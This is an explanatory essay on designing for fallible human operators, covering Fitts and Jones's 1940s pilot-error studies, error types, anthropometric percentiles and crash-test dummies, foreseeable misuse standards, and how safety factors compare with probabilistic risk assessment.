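# Designing for Ordinary, Fallible Operators: Safety Margins, Human Factors and Error Handling

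## Why engineers design for people who make mistakes

Human factors engineering, also called ergonomics or usability engineering, fits machines to the people who use them, including cockpits, car dashboards, reactor control rooms, infusion pumps and software. Its practitioners assume that operators, the people who control or use a system, will sometimes misread a dial, forget a step or press the wrong button, and that good training will make these mistakes rarer but won't eliminate them. Structural engineers treat steel in much the same way, estimating how far a real beam may fall short of a flawless one and adding strength to cover the difference. Applying this approach to people took hold only in the 1940s, largely in military aviation.

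### From the pilot to the cockpit

Until then engineers designed machines, and psychologists looked for the best ways to select and train the people who would run them. Paul Fitts, who headed the psychology branch at Wright Field, the US air force's engineering centre in Ohio, complained in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (1949) that psychologists usually took the engineer's product as given and only helped people adapt to it. The war had strained this arrangement by producing many complex machines at once, and Chapanis, Garner and colleagues admitted in *Lectures on Men and Machines* (1947) that much of the research meant to fix the problem began too late to help.

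According to Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis had to find out in 1943 why crews of P-47 fighters and B-17 and B-25 bombers so often pulled up the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps, the hinged panels on the wing that add lift at low speed. Chapanis saw that the two controls sat side by side, and that most were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls sat apart and worked differently, and copilots never made this error. As a quick fix, mechanics put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, so that crews could tell them apart by touch. Engineers now call this shape coding. Roscoe reports that crews of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels by mistake after landing, and that the two shapes became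 standard worldwide after the war.

The story is probably right in outline, but the evidence for its details is thin. Roscoe wrote more than fifty years later, largely from memory, and gives no counts from before and after the change. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, tells it in nearly the same words, so it adds little support. In a forum thread, *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, one contributor objects that the P-47's flap lever moved forward and its gear lever sideways, and that the two felt quite different in the hand. A forum post is weak evidence too, but the objection is specific, and the P-47 may not belong in the story.

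In 1947, Fitts and Captain Richard Jones provided better evidence that the problem went beyond a few badly laid-out bombers. They had collected 460 accounts of errors in operating aircraft controls, through interviews and written reports. In a passage Walsh quotes, they describe the custom of holding engineers responsible for accidents due to failed equipment, and the people in charge of selection, training and operations responsible for accidents due to pilot error. Fitts and Jones started instead from the idea that many accidents "result directly from the manner in which equipment is designed". *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a post-war newspaper report, gives figures for an air force study that is almost certainly this one. Half the errors were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control. Confusing flaps with wheels accounted for one in eight of all errors.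 Nearly a fifth were errors of adjustment, such as moving a control too far or too slowly, and nearly another fifth were cases of forgetting. In the rest, pilots moved a control the wrong way, moved it without meaning to, or could not reach it.

In a companion report on instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, Fitts and Jones (1947) sorted 270 errors into nine classes. The largest class, at 18%, was misreading instruments with several pointers or a rotating dial behind a window. Reversals, in which the pilot read an indicator backwards and then made a correction that worsened the problem, made up 17%. The most common single error was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which made up 13% of all the accounts. Pilots at every level of experience made these errors. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should be able to remove most of them, once researchers had worked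 out what proper design was.

That last claim was a judgement that the survey could not test. The accounts were anonymous recollections, and nobody counted how often pilots had used each control without trouble, so the percentages are shares of the remembered errors and do not show how often a pilot fails. Fitts later described the method as a way of finding problems worth an experiment. Still, the error classes have lasted. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) used adapted versions of the original questions to collect errors from car drivers and computer users, and found that the control-error classes carried over well and the instrument-reading classes less so. The Flight Safety Foundation wrote in 2001 that switch-selection and instrument-reading errors had persisted since the 1940s.

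Fitts also had an arithmetical reason for attending to the human part of a system. If the errors of the parts are independent of each other, their squares add:

σ²(total) = σ²(machine) + σ²(human)

Suppose the machine contributes a typical error of 10 units and the person 50. The total is √(100 + 2,500), or about 51. Eliminating the machine's error reduces the total to 50, an improvement of 2%, while halving the person's error reduces it to about 27. A better dial or a better pilot could halve the person's error, and the formula gives the same total either way. Choosing between them requires knowing what kind of error people are making.

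### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Most of the field now uses the vocabulary of the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason. A slip is the right intention carried out wrongly, as when someone who wants the fourth floor presses the button for the fifth. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a driver sets a coffee cup on the roof of the car and drives off. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out correctly. For example, a cook throws water on burning oil, believing that water puts out any fire. In a violation, someone deliberately breaks a rule, often for convenience and without any wish to harm, as when someone who is late drives at 60 in a 50 zone.

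The distinctions matter because each type needs a different remedy. The bomber crews already knew which control raised the wheels, so a reminder would not have helped. They needed a signal when they grasped the wrong lever, and the rubber tyre gave them one. But no knob shape helps a pilot who wrongly believes that the wheels should come up, because this pilot will find the right lever and pull it. Designers can address mistakes like this with clearer information, and instructors can address them with better teaching. Lapses call for a checklist, a reminder or a forcing function, which is a feature that blocks the next step until the operator has done the right one. In the case of violations, the driver knows the limit and can read the speedometer, so enforcement might work, or removing whatever makes the rule a nuisance.

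Practice can make a slip more likely. TIME's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a copilot who acted on habits from the DC-4 while flying a Constellation, which has its landing-gear lever where the DC-4 has its flap lever. The wheels came up and the plane dropped seven feet onto the runway. The crew and 26 passengers were unhurt, but the $750,000 aircraft was a write-off. More hours in the DC-4 would have strengthened the habit, so the way to prevent this sort of slip is to put the levers in the same place in every aircraft.

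Accidents often combine these types. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) describes an air cadet whose instructor had told the class to descend to 10,000 feet and practise spins there. The cadet began a spin at 18,000 feet instead, which was a violation. Cadets had standing instructions to bail out of any spin that continued down to 3,000 feet. He read the altimeter as 3,000 feet when it showed 13,000, and jumped. Jumping was right given what he believed, so this was a mistake that began with a misread dial. An investigator could correctly write "pilot error" on the form, but nobody reading it would learn that the altimeter needed work.

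### Use error

Medical-device regulators have tried to settle this by writing "use error" where most people would say "user error". The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, and whose result was not what the user expected, was not caused solely by device failure, and caused or could have caused harm. The international standard for usability engineering, IEC 62366-1, has a similar definition, which MedDeviceGuide summarises as an act or omission that leads to a different result than intended.

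Neither definition assigns fault. "Use error" means only that the interaction went wrong and leaves the cause open, whereas "user error" blames the user before anyone has examined the device and suggests that the remedy lies with the user. Newman (2019), writing for device makers, tells them to treat a use error as a defect, equivalent to a broken component or a software fault. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. For use errors, the FDA tells manufacturers to give more weight to severity, because the probability is very hard to estimate and many such errors surface only when testers watch people use the device.

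The term is harder to apply to deliberate acts. The FDA excludes "abnormal use", meaning acts such as reckless use and sabotage that no reasonable interface design could control. It does not excuse manufacturers from bad habits they could have foreseen and designed against. According to Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating*, the international standard has excluded a much broader range of intentional acts. For example, a nurse who routinely silences an alarm because it goes off all night for no reason commits a violation, and under the broader exclusion a manufacturer might deny responsibility for it. The FDA's approach seems better here, since the nurse's habit is predictable and the manufacturer caused the false alarms.

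### Four questions about a gas stove

An engineer who accepts that operators err still has several separate decisions to make:

1. Whom does the design assume?
2. How much margin does it add, in strength, distance or time?
3. How does it prevent errors?
4. What happens after an error?

The natural gas burned in a stove has almost no smell, so gas companies add an odorant. US pipeline rules require that a person with a normal sense of smell be able to notice the gas at one-fifth of the concentration at which it can explode. Natural gas can explode at about 5% of the air, so it must be noticeable at about 1%. The rule's assumed operator, the person for whom the design is meant to be safe, is awake and can smell. Plenty of cooks, many of them old, have a poor sense of smell, and the odorant protects them less or not at all.

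The factor of five is a safety margin that can be expressed as time. In a kitchen of 30 cubic metres, a 3-kilowatt burner that someone has turned on but not lit releases roughly 0.28 cubic metres of gas an hour. If the gas mixed evenly and no fresh air came in, the smell would become obvious after about an hour, and the room would become explosive after a little more than five. In a real kitchen the margin can be much shorter, because the gas is lighter than air and mixes unevenly, so a pocket near the burner or the ceiling can ignite sooner.

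On many stoves, the cook has to push a knob in before it will turn, so a passing hip or a small child is less likely to open the valve. Laying out the knobs in the same pattern as the burners helps prevent the cook from turning the wrong one. Other machines go further with interlocks, which physically block a dangerous action.

Some cooks will leave an unlit burner on, or let a pot boil over and put out the flame. Many stoves guard against this with a thermocouple, a small metal probe that sits in the flame and generates a weak current while it is hot. The current holds the gas valve open. When the flame dies, the probe cools, the current fades and a spring shuts the valve, usually within about a minute. This is forgiving design, which keeps an error from causing serious harm once someone has made it. Road engineers who follow Vision Zero, the Swedish policy of designing out deaths and serious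 injuries, apply the same idea to crashes.

But the thermocouple doesn't protect against a pan of oil forgotten on a lit burner. The flame keeps the probe hot, so the valve stays open, as designed, while the oil heats towards ignition. Some newer stoves have a sensor under the pan for this case. On all the others, the remaining safeguard is a cook who knows not to leave the kitchen.

### The case for selecting and training people

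The older tradition of improving the operator rather than the machine survives for good reasons, one of which is speed. Roscoe, who spent a career in cockpit design, thought that design could make the greatest and most abrupt differences to performance, but that managers could improve selection and training more readily. An air force cannot rebuild the cockpits of thousands of aircraft in a month, but it can give every crew a checklist. The US Army's air arm introduced checklists after a B-17 prototype crashed at Wright Field in 1935 because its crew had forgotten to release the locks that hold the control surfaces still on the ground.

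Selected and trained people do perform better. In one experiment in the volume Fitts edited, blindfolded men tried to reproduce a set pressure on a control stick. At one pound of pressure, the standard deviation of their attempts was 0.21 pounds for 20 pilots and 0.32 for 13 non-pilots. At 40 pounds, the figures were 2.40 and 2.62. The pilots had been both selected and trained, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Further experience seems to have added little, since pilots with under 800 flying hours did about as well as those with over 1,000.

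The case for training is strongest where design can help least, in mistakes made during emergencies that no engineer foresaw. The case for discipline is similarly strong for violations, and the FDA concedes that design cannot control reckless use. Practical people in the 1940s also saw design and training as compatible. In the newspaper report on pilot errors, Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, asked for both standard cockpits and more training.

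Fitts thought the balance still favoured design. He reported that minor changes to equipment frequently improved performance by much more than months of intensive training or careful screening of operators. He ran the unit that did this research, so he may have overstated the effect. But even if he did, design can help where operators cannot be screened or tested. An airline can turn applicants away and test its pilots every year, but a stove maker cannot do this with its customers. The FDA's list of people who may operate a medical device includes patients treating themselves and parents treating their children.

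## Which person a design assumes

Designers who cannot screen their users still have to decide which of them to protect. Some design for the average user, hoping to suit the most people. Others design for a range of the population, such as everyone between the 5th and 95th percentiles of height, which leaves out the shortest 5% and the tallest 5%. Where people need a licence or a training course to use a machine, designers can design for the least capable person who qualifies. Makers who sell to the public usually have to allow for foreseeable misuse, so they have to consider what people will do with the product as well as who they are.

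### The average man

A doorway built to the height of the average man would make about half of all men stoop. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used this example to warn US Air Force engineers against designing for the average. A doorway built for men 6 feet 1 inch tall would let 95% of airmen through upright. Daniels also argued that the average is an even worse guide when a design depends on several measurements at once.

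Daniels chose ten measurements useful for designing clothing from a 1950 survey of 4,063 flying personnel. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread.) For height, this meant roughly 174 to 178 cm. Daniels admitted that any such definition was arbitrary. He chose this one because it covered the middle 25 to 30% of men and, for most measurements, at least one full clothing size. He also rounded the limits to whole centimetres, which made the neck range unusually wide.

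He then removed everyone who was not of average height, then everyone left who did not have an average chest, and so on. The last column below shows how many men would have remained after each step if the ten measurements had been unrelated. It is 4,063 multiplied by the share of all the men who were average on each measurement up to that step.

| Measurement | Share of all men in range | Men remaining | Expected if unrelated |
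|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 26% | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 25% | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 31% | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 27% | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk circumference | 27% | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 27% | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 42% | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 24% | 3 | 0.17 |
| Thigh circumference | 27% | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 25% | 0 | 0.01 |

If the measurements were unrelated, chance would therefore leave about 0.01 men after ten steps, so the famous result of zero is to be expected. The ninth row is more informative because two men remained, whereas chance would have left 0.05. Body measurements are correlated. A tall man tends to have long arms and legs, so a man who has passed on height is more likely than most to pass on sleeve length. If the correlation were perfect, the same quarter of the men would pass every test, leaving about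 a thousand. The real numbers are much closer to what unrelated measurements would produce than to what perfectly correlated ones would.

The zero also depends on how narrowly Daniels drew the range. Had he allowed one full standard deviation on either side of the mean, about 68% of men would have passed each test, and around 90 men would have passed all ten even if the measurements were unrelated. But his point holds for a wider range. He looked at 100 measurements of one of the two men who had passed the first nine tests, and only 62 fell in the middle 40% of the population. Another 29 were below the 30th percentile and nine were above the 70th, so even one of the most average men in the Air Force was small in many places.

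Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise on newer data. They widened the range to 0.35 standard deviations because 0.3 included too few people. Three of 6,068 US military personnel (about one in 2,000) passed all ten tests, and none of 2,391 North American and European civilians did. All three were men, and no women remained in the military sample after the sixth measurement. The average of a mixed group can easily fall between the men's average and the women's, and so describe few people of either sex.

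### The story about the seats

Daniels's note probably did not have the effect it is now famous for. According to 99% Invisible's *On Average*, the Air Force responded quickly with adjustable seats and pedals, and "pilot performance soared". Pettys-Baker and colleagues, relying on a popular book, likewise present the survey as a response to a run of crashes.

Fighters had adjustable seats before Daniels wrote. In a 1946 report for the Army Air Forces, Randall and colleagues said that seats commonly slid up and down on tubes, but that the tubes leaned the wrong way. Raising the seat 3.5 inches for a short pilot also moved him 0.9 inches farther from the rudder pedals. According to Hertzberg and Daniels's 1952 account, the 1950 survey was needed mainly to provide new measurements for skin-tight garments, which crews had to wear to withstand the stresses of faster aircraft. The survey was not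 a response to crashes.

The story is right that cockpits fitted many pilots badly. *Statistical Concepts in Design* (McConville and Churchill, 1976) describes how the Army had once limited fighter pilots to 68 inches in height, then lifted its limits in the Second World War, when it needed more aircrew than the rules allowed, but the aircraft stayed the same size. During the war, Army anthropologists made manikins, which were jointed cardboard-style drawing figures, in three sizes: 65.5, 69 and 73.5 inches tall. They expected a cockpit that suited all three to fit about 90% of aircrew, so the Army was designing for a range of bodies several years before Daniels argued against designing for the average.

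### What a percentile range leaves out

Designing for a range is better than designing for an average, but designers can easily overestimate how many people a range covers. Limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles exclude 10% of people on one measurement. If a cockpit depends on a pilot's sitting height, arm reach and leg length, the limits on each measurement may exclude a different 10%.

In *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population as the Result of Imposed Multivariate*, Moroney and Smith (1972) counted how many of 1,547 naval aviators fell outside percentile limits on at least one of 13 measurements relevant to a cockpit. The 5th-to-95th-percentile limits excluded 814 of them, or 52.6%. They would have excluded 10% if the same people had been extreme on every measurement, and about 75% if the measurements had been unrelated. The wider 3rd-to-98th-percentile limits, which the military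 then required for aircraft cockpits, still excluded 32%.

A measurement tends to remove fewer additional people when it is closely correlated with one already applied. Sitting height removed 152 aviators. Seated eye height, which has a correlation of 0.93 with sitting height (1 is perfect), removed only 57 more. Arm reach, which has a correlation of just 0.38 with sitting height, removed another 110.

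These figures overstate how many aviators could not have flown. Moroney and Smith excluded people at both ends of every measurement, but usually only one end matters in a real cockpit. A long-armed pilot can still reach a switch placed for a short-armed one. About two-thirds of the excluded aviators fell outside the range on only one or two measurements, a problem that an adjustable seat might fix. Still, a manufacturer's claim that a cockpit fits "the 5th to the 95th percentile" does not mean that it fits 90% of pilots.

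Designers often make the problem worse by drawing a "95th-percentile person" who is at the 95th percentile in every part, which no real person can be. McConville and Churchill divided the body into 14 vertical segments, from sole to top of head, and added up the 95th-percentile length of each for women in the US Air Force. The total was 202.2 cm, which is 30 cm more than the actual 95th-percentile height and 19 cm more than the height of the tallest of the 1,905 women measured. The total is too large because few women are long in every segment. Makers of manikins avoid this by fixing some dimensions at the 95th percentile and letting those determine the rest. If they fix both total height and torso length, for example, the legs come out too short.

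Designers have a practical reason to leave some people out. Among US Air Force men in 1967, the middle 90% spanned about 20 cm of height, and covering the remaining 10% would have taken another 15 cm. McConville and Churchill thought it almost impossible to design for more than 90 to 95% without compromising the equipment for everyone else. That is sometimes true, but they were writing about populations the military had already selected, and their argument doesn't cover who ends up in the 5 or 10% left out.

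*Designing Military Cockpits to Support a Broad Range of Personnel Body Sizes* (Lindsey, Ganey and Carroll, 2019) reports that the US Air Force's 1996 height limits excluded 6% of men and more than half of women from being pilots. For a newer training aircraft, the military replaced single percentiles with a set of whole-body cases, each a combination of measurements found in real people, such as a short torso with long legs. When tested on the measurements of Brazilian Air Force pilots, this approach fit more people than percentile limits did, but fewer than its supporters had suggested.

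Percentiles are also useful for abilities, such as the reaction times that road engineers assume. They work less well for skill, which is much harder to measure on a single scale.

### Pilots without exceptional skill

Aviation regulators define the pilot's assumed skill in words. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.143 General* (2014) requires that a transport aeroplane's pilot be able to move smoothly between flight conditions "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control and maneuverability* (2025) repeats the phrase for light-sport aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft against these rules, and its *Human Factors* lists some twenty topics, from take-off and landing to emergency exits, on which the rules prohibit designs that need exceptional pilots.

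Other rules refer to average skill. The current rules for small aeroplanes in the Code of Federal Regulations require approach and landing procedures that let "a pilot of average skill" land consistently within the published distance without damage or injury. For airlines, *14 C.F.R. Part 121* requires the FAA to check that crews of average skill can consistently carry out abandoned-landing procedures in service.

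Read literally, these phrases set different standards. A landing that required 70th-percentile skill would not call for exceptional ability, but it would be too hard for the average pilot. A landing that the average pilot could only just manage would be too hard for nearly half of all pilots. The word "consistently" helps, since a pilot who can do something every time has some ability to spare. The regulators most likely mean an ordinary, properly trained pilot in both cases. Neither phrase refers to the weakest licensed pilot, and the design rules rely on licensing tests to keep that pilot good enough.

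Flight testers have to turn a design's assumptions about the pilot into a pass or a fail. For strength, the FAA can use numbers. Under its *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), a manufacturer can show that the controls are not too heavy by measuring the force on the stick in a turn that adds 0.5 g (half the force of gravity). The average force must not exceed 120 pounds per g, or 60 pounds for that turn.

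Skill and alertness come down to a test pilot's judgement of how much work it took to get the aeroplane to behave. One danger is pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive slightly late and make the aeroplane swing further each time. The guide has four ratings for it:

- **Satisfactory** means that the pilot has to compensate very little, if at all.
- **Adequate** means that the pilot can prevent the unwanted motion, but only with considerable effort or by doing the task less well.
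- **Controllable** means that the task cannot be done properly, though the pilot can recover by making gentler corrections.
- **Unsatisfactory** means that the pilot has to let go of the control or hold it still to stop the swinging.

The rating an aeroplane needs depends on the circumstances. In the guide's example of a tracking task at cruising speed, the aeroplane must be satisfactory in the normal range of manoeuvres. At the limits of its range of manoeuvres, or after an improbable failure of the system that steadies it, an adequate rating is enough. If both apply, it need only be controllable. The FAA therefore asks more of pilots in rare and difficult conditions, when a frightened pilot may be least able to cope. Boeing took a similar risk in its assumptions about how crews would respond to a fault on the 737 MAX.

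Test pilots are also exceptional, and may correct a fault without noticing. The guide warns that this unconscious compensation could hide a tendency to oscillate. To guard against it, the tracking tasks are long and irregular, so that pilots cannot learn what comes next. This makes the test harder for an expert, but it does not show how an ordinary pilot would perform at the end of a long day. The obvious remedy is to test line pilots with a range of experience and count how often they fail, though a small sample of volunteers would reveal little about rare failures.

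### Women in crash tests

Car makers cannot use volunteers in crashes, so they build dummies to represent the people they design for. The Hybrid III, the dummy they have used most in frontal tests since the 1970s, represents a 50th-percentile man of that time, about 175 cm tall and 78 kg. The female version represents a 5th-percentile woman, about 152 cm and 49 kg, and its designers scaled much of it down from the male dummy. Engineers who test with this pair assume that belts and airbags that protect both sizes will also protect people in between.

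That is the percentile argument again, with the same weakness. An average-sized woman is 13 cm shorter than an average-sized man, but her pelvis and neck also differ in shape and strength, and she usually sits closer to the wheel. A design could therefore pass with both dummies and still suit her badly.

Women fare worse than men in crashes. In 2011, Bose and colleagues at the University of Virginia analysed US crashes from 1998 to 2008 and estimated that a belted female driver had 47% higher odds of severe injury than a belted man in a comparable crash. It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the choice of dummy. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2021 that much of the difference in injuries came from the vehicles women drive, which tend to be smaller and lighter, and the kinds of crash they have. But women were still more likely to suffer moderate injuries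 in similar frontal crashes, especially to the legs. The gap in deaths has narrowed. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimated that women's risk of dying was about 18% higher than men's in cars of model years 1960 to 2009 and about 6% higher in those of 2010 to 2020. Better belts and airbags seem to have helped women most, even though nobody designed them around an average woman.

US and European regulators use a female dummy in some frontal crash tests, but it represents a small woman, at the 5th percentile. The US safety standard for frontal crashes includes tests with this dummy in both front seats. The US government's five-star frontal rating uses an average man as the driver and the small woman as the passenger, and so does UN Regulation 137, which European countries apply to full-width frontal crashes. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation presented a more advanced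 female dummy, the THOR-05F, with many more sensors. Regulators had not yet added it to the tests, and it also represents a woman at the 5th percentile. In 2022, Swedish researchers led by Astrid Linder had presented a dummy of an average woman, 162 cm and 62 kg, for testing rear impacts, where women suffer more whiplash than men. At the end of 2025, neither US nor European law required a test with a dummy of that size.

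The usual objection to adding a crash dummy of an average woman is cost. Every extra dummy means more crash tests, and a carmaker will not test every kind of body. Computer models of the human body make it cheaper to try many sizes, but somebody still has to check the models against physical tests and injury data. An average woman seems a better use of the next test than a second average man, because she is a common occupant and neither of the two existing dummies has her shape, though one is taller than she is and the other shorter.

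### Foreseeable misuse

The people described so far use the product more or less as its maker intended. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, also requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it defines as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include carelessness, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, taking the easiest route through a task, and pressure to keep a machine running. The European Union's 2023 machinery regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, defines such misuse in nearly the same way.

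Suppose a metal press starts only when the worker holds down two buttons, one with each hand, to keep both hands out of the way. A worker paid by the piece tapes down one button and feeds the press with the free hand. This is a violation, because the worker knows the instructions forbid it. It is also easy to predict, and a designer can wire the press so that each new stroke starts only after the worker has released both buttons.

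Under ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, misuse can likewise be deliberate or accidental, and manufacturers must consider lay users as well as professionals. They must therefore consider that a patient may reuse a disposable needle to save money, even if the packet says "single use". They do not have to account for abnormal use, in the FDA's sense. Between these cases, much depends on what the manufacturer could have known.

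What a manufacturer must assume about operators changes as evidence comes in. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to keep collecting information after a device goes on sale and to review their risk analysis against it. A company might honestly fail to foresee that nurses would tape over an alarm. Once it learns of the tape from complaints, it has to plan for nurses doing this.

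## What safety factors cover and what they do not

Once designers have decided whom to protect, they have to decide how much strength to add beyond what the job needs. The usual measure is the safety factor, the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load its designer expects it to bear. A hook that breaks at 5 tonnes and is designed to lift at most 1 tonne has a safety factor of 5. "Safety margin" is a wider term that also covers extra distance and time. Aircraft engineers also use "margin of safety", which Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads* defines as the safety factor minus one, written as a percentage, so a factor of 1.5 is a margin of 50%.

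Aviation rules define limit load as the highest load that engineers expect an aircraft to meet in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by the safety factor, which the Code of Federal Regulations sets at 1.5 for transport aircraft unless another rule specifies otherwise. The structure has to carry limit load without harmful permanent bending, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. In *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022), the FAA assumes that an aeroplane meets its limit load once in its lifetime and never meets its ultimate load.

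The safety factor of 1.5 came more from habit and metallurgy than from any calculation of risk. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reports that in the 1920s and early 1930s engineers designed aircraft only against breaking, in three situations: the start of a dive recovery, the final pull-up and inverted flight. They set no limit on permanent bending. The US Army's air arm adopted the factor of 1.5 in the 1930s. The usual explanation is that the aluminium alloys of the time broke at about one and a half times the stress at which they began to bend permanently, so an aeroplane that just avoided bending permanently at limit load would have had roughly that reserve anyway.

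Other industries use very different factors. In 1978, Muller and Schmid reviewed the history of safety factors for the US Air Force, covering spacecraft and missiles as well as aeroplanes.

| Structure | Typical factor | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | 1.25 | Highest expected load and breaking load |
| Crewed spacecraft | 1.4 | Highest expected load and breaking load |
| Transport aircraft | 1.5 | Highest expected load and breaking load |
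| Steel beam in a US building | 1.67 | Design load and the load at which the steel starts to yield |
| Pressure vessel under the main US code | 3.5 | Working stress and the breaking stress of the metal |
| European lift with three or more ropes | 12 | Load on a rope with a full car at the lowest floor and the rope's breaking load |

Lifts' larger safety factor does not make them eight times as safe as aeroplanes. Lift ropes wear, and they bend over a pulley every time the car moves, so a rope in service may be much weaker than a new one. Every extra kilogram on an aircraft uses fuel and reduces payload, so aircraft makers spend heavily on testing and inspection to determine loads and strengths more precisely instead of adding material. The comparison is also unreliable because engineers base the factor on different loads and strengths. SafetyCulture's *Factor of Safety* lists 4 to 6 for steelwork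 in buildings, about three times the figure above, without explaining which load or strength the ratio uses.

### Ordinary variation

The engineering blog post *Factors of safety* (2025) explains the size of a safety factor with two bell-shaped curves, one for the load and one for the strength. Where the curves overlap, the load can exceed the strength. The less certain engineers are about either, the wider its curve is and the larger the factor they need to keep the curves apart. A water tank needs a smaller factor than most structures because its capacity limits the load.

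Modern building codes give each source of uncertainty its own number, called a partial factor. For steel beams in the United States, the main condition is:

1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load ≤ 0.9 × strength

Dead load is the weight of the building itself, which engineers can calculate quite closely. Live load is people, furniture and other things that come and go. With separate factors for the two loads, a beam carrying 80 units of dead load and 20 of live load needs a strength of about 142, while a beam carrying 20 of dead load and 80 of live load needs about 169. A single factor would give both beams the same strength. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, describe the use of separate factors as a combination of the single factor and a full calculation of probabilities, because code writers study how loads and strengths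 vary before they choose the factors.

### When someone makes a gross error

Take a part whose strength averages 150 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The load on it averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and both follow the normal bell curve. The ratio of the averages is 1.5. (This is a much thinner reserve than the 1.5 in aviation, which starts from the highest expected load and not the average one.) The average gap between strength and load is 50. If the two vary independently, Fitts's sum of squares gives the standard deviation of the gap:

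√(10² + 15²) ≈ 18.0

The part fails when the gap falls below zero, which is 2.77 standard deviations (50 ÷ 18.0) below its average. The chance of this is about 0.0028, or one use in 360. If the designer raises the average strength by 20%, to 180, the average gap becomes 4.44 standard deviations and failure becomes 600 times less likely, with a chance of about 0.000005, or one in 220,000.

Now suppose that in one use out of 1,000 someone makes a gross error, such as a crane driver hooking up the wrong container, and the average load doubles to 200. This assumed rate is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion.

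| | Average strength 150 | Average strength 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in ordinary use | 0.0028 | 0.000005 |
| Chance of failure under the doubled load | 0.997 | 0.87 |
| Chance of failure over all uses | 0.0038 | 0.0009 |

The 600-fold gain has shrunk to about fourfold. Gross errors cause about a quarter of the weaker part's failures and more than 99% of the stronger part's. Further strengthening is now a poor use of money, because raising the average strength to 210 would reduce the total to about 0.0003, whereas a check that caught nine out of ten gross errors would reduce it to about 0.00009 with no extra metal.

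A safety factor protects people from smaller errors. If the crane driver overloads the part by 20% instead of 100%, the chance of failure is about 0.05 with the weaker part and 0.0004 with the stronger one. The factor helps little when an error is large compared with the reserve.

If code writers have chosen safety factors well, ordinary variation should cause few collapses, and surveys of structural failures support this. In a 1981 review of 120 cases, Walker attributed about 10% to random variation in loads, materials and workmanship, and the largest share, 43%, to engineers' poor grasp of the loads or of how the structure would behave. Matousek and Schneider, who studied some 800 cases at ETH Zurich in the 1970s, also attributed most of the harm to human error. Neither survey is a random sample, because the researchers could study only failures that came to someone's attention. Walker's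 largest category also combines engineers' mistakes with gaps in the knowledge of the time.

In 1993 the engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk. In their opinion, adjusting the factors affects economy and how well a building serves its users, while gross error in design or construction is the greatest danger to the public. The surveys support this view for today's buildings, but those buildings already have the factors. In the example, cutting the strength from 180 back to 150 would make ordinary variation the main cause of failure again.

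### Factors or probabilities

Many engineers would prefer to calculate the chance of failure directly, through probabilistic risk assessment, and to drop safety factors. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A safety factor does not fix the chance of failure.
2. Engineers should spend money where it reduces risk the most, and for this they need chances they can compare.
3. They can estimate those chances well enough.
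4. Therefore probabilities should replace factors.

Two parts with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failure. Both might have an average strength of 150 and an average load of 100, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. Assuming strength and load are independent and normally distributed, a part for which both standard deviations are 5 has a chance of failure below one in a trillion. If the standard deviation is 30 for load and 10 for strength, the chance is about one in 18.

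Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, also accept much of the second step. They consider probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures. They reject the third step, arguing that in most applications uncertainty prevents engineers from determining an objective probability of failure or value for the damage.

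The example supports them, because very small probabilities depend heavily on the assumptions. If the load's standard deviation is 20 rather than 15, the stronger part fails about 40 times as often as first calculated. An engineer would need a lot of data on extreme loads to tell these cases apart. Experience seldom corrects the estimate either. According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and they generally don't know its real reserves of strength because most structures never collapse.

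Defenders of probability can reply that a probability can express an engineer's degree of belief, including doubts about the data and the model, rather than an objective frequency. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) thinks this approach should in principle cover all the uncertainties. He notes, however, that in practice engineers still add other protections, such as quality assurance and robustness design, which aims to keep local damage from bringing down the whole structure.

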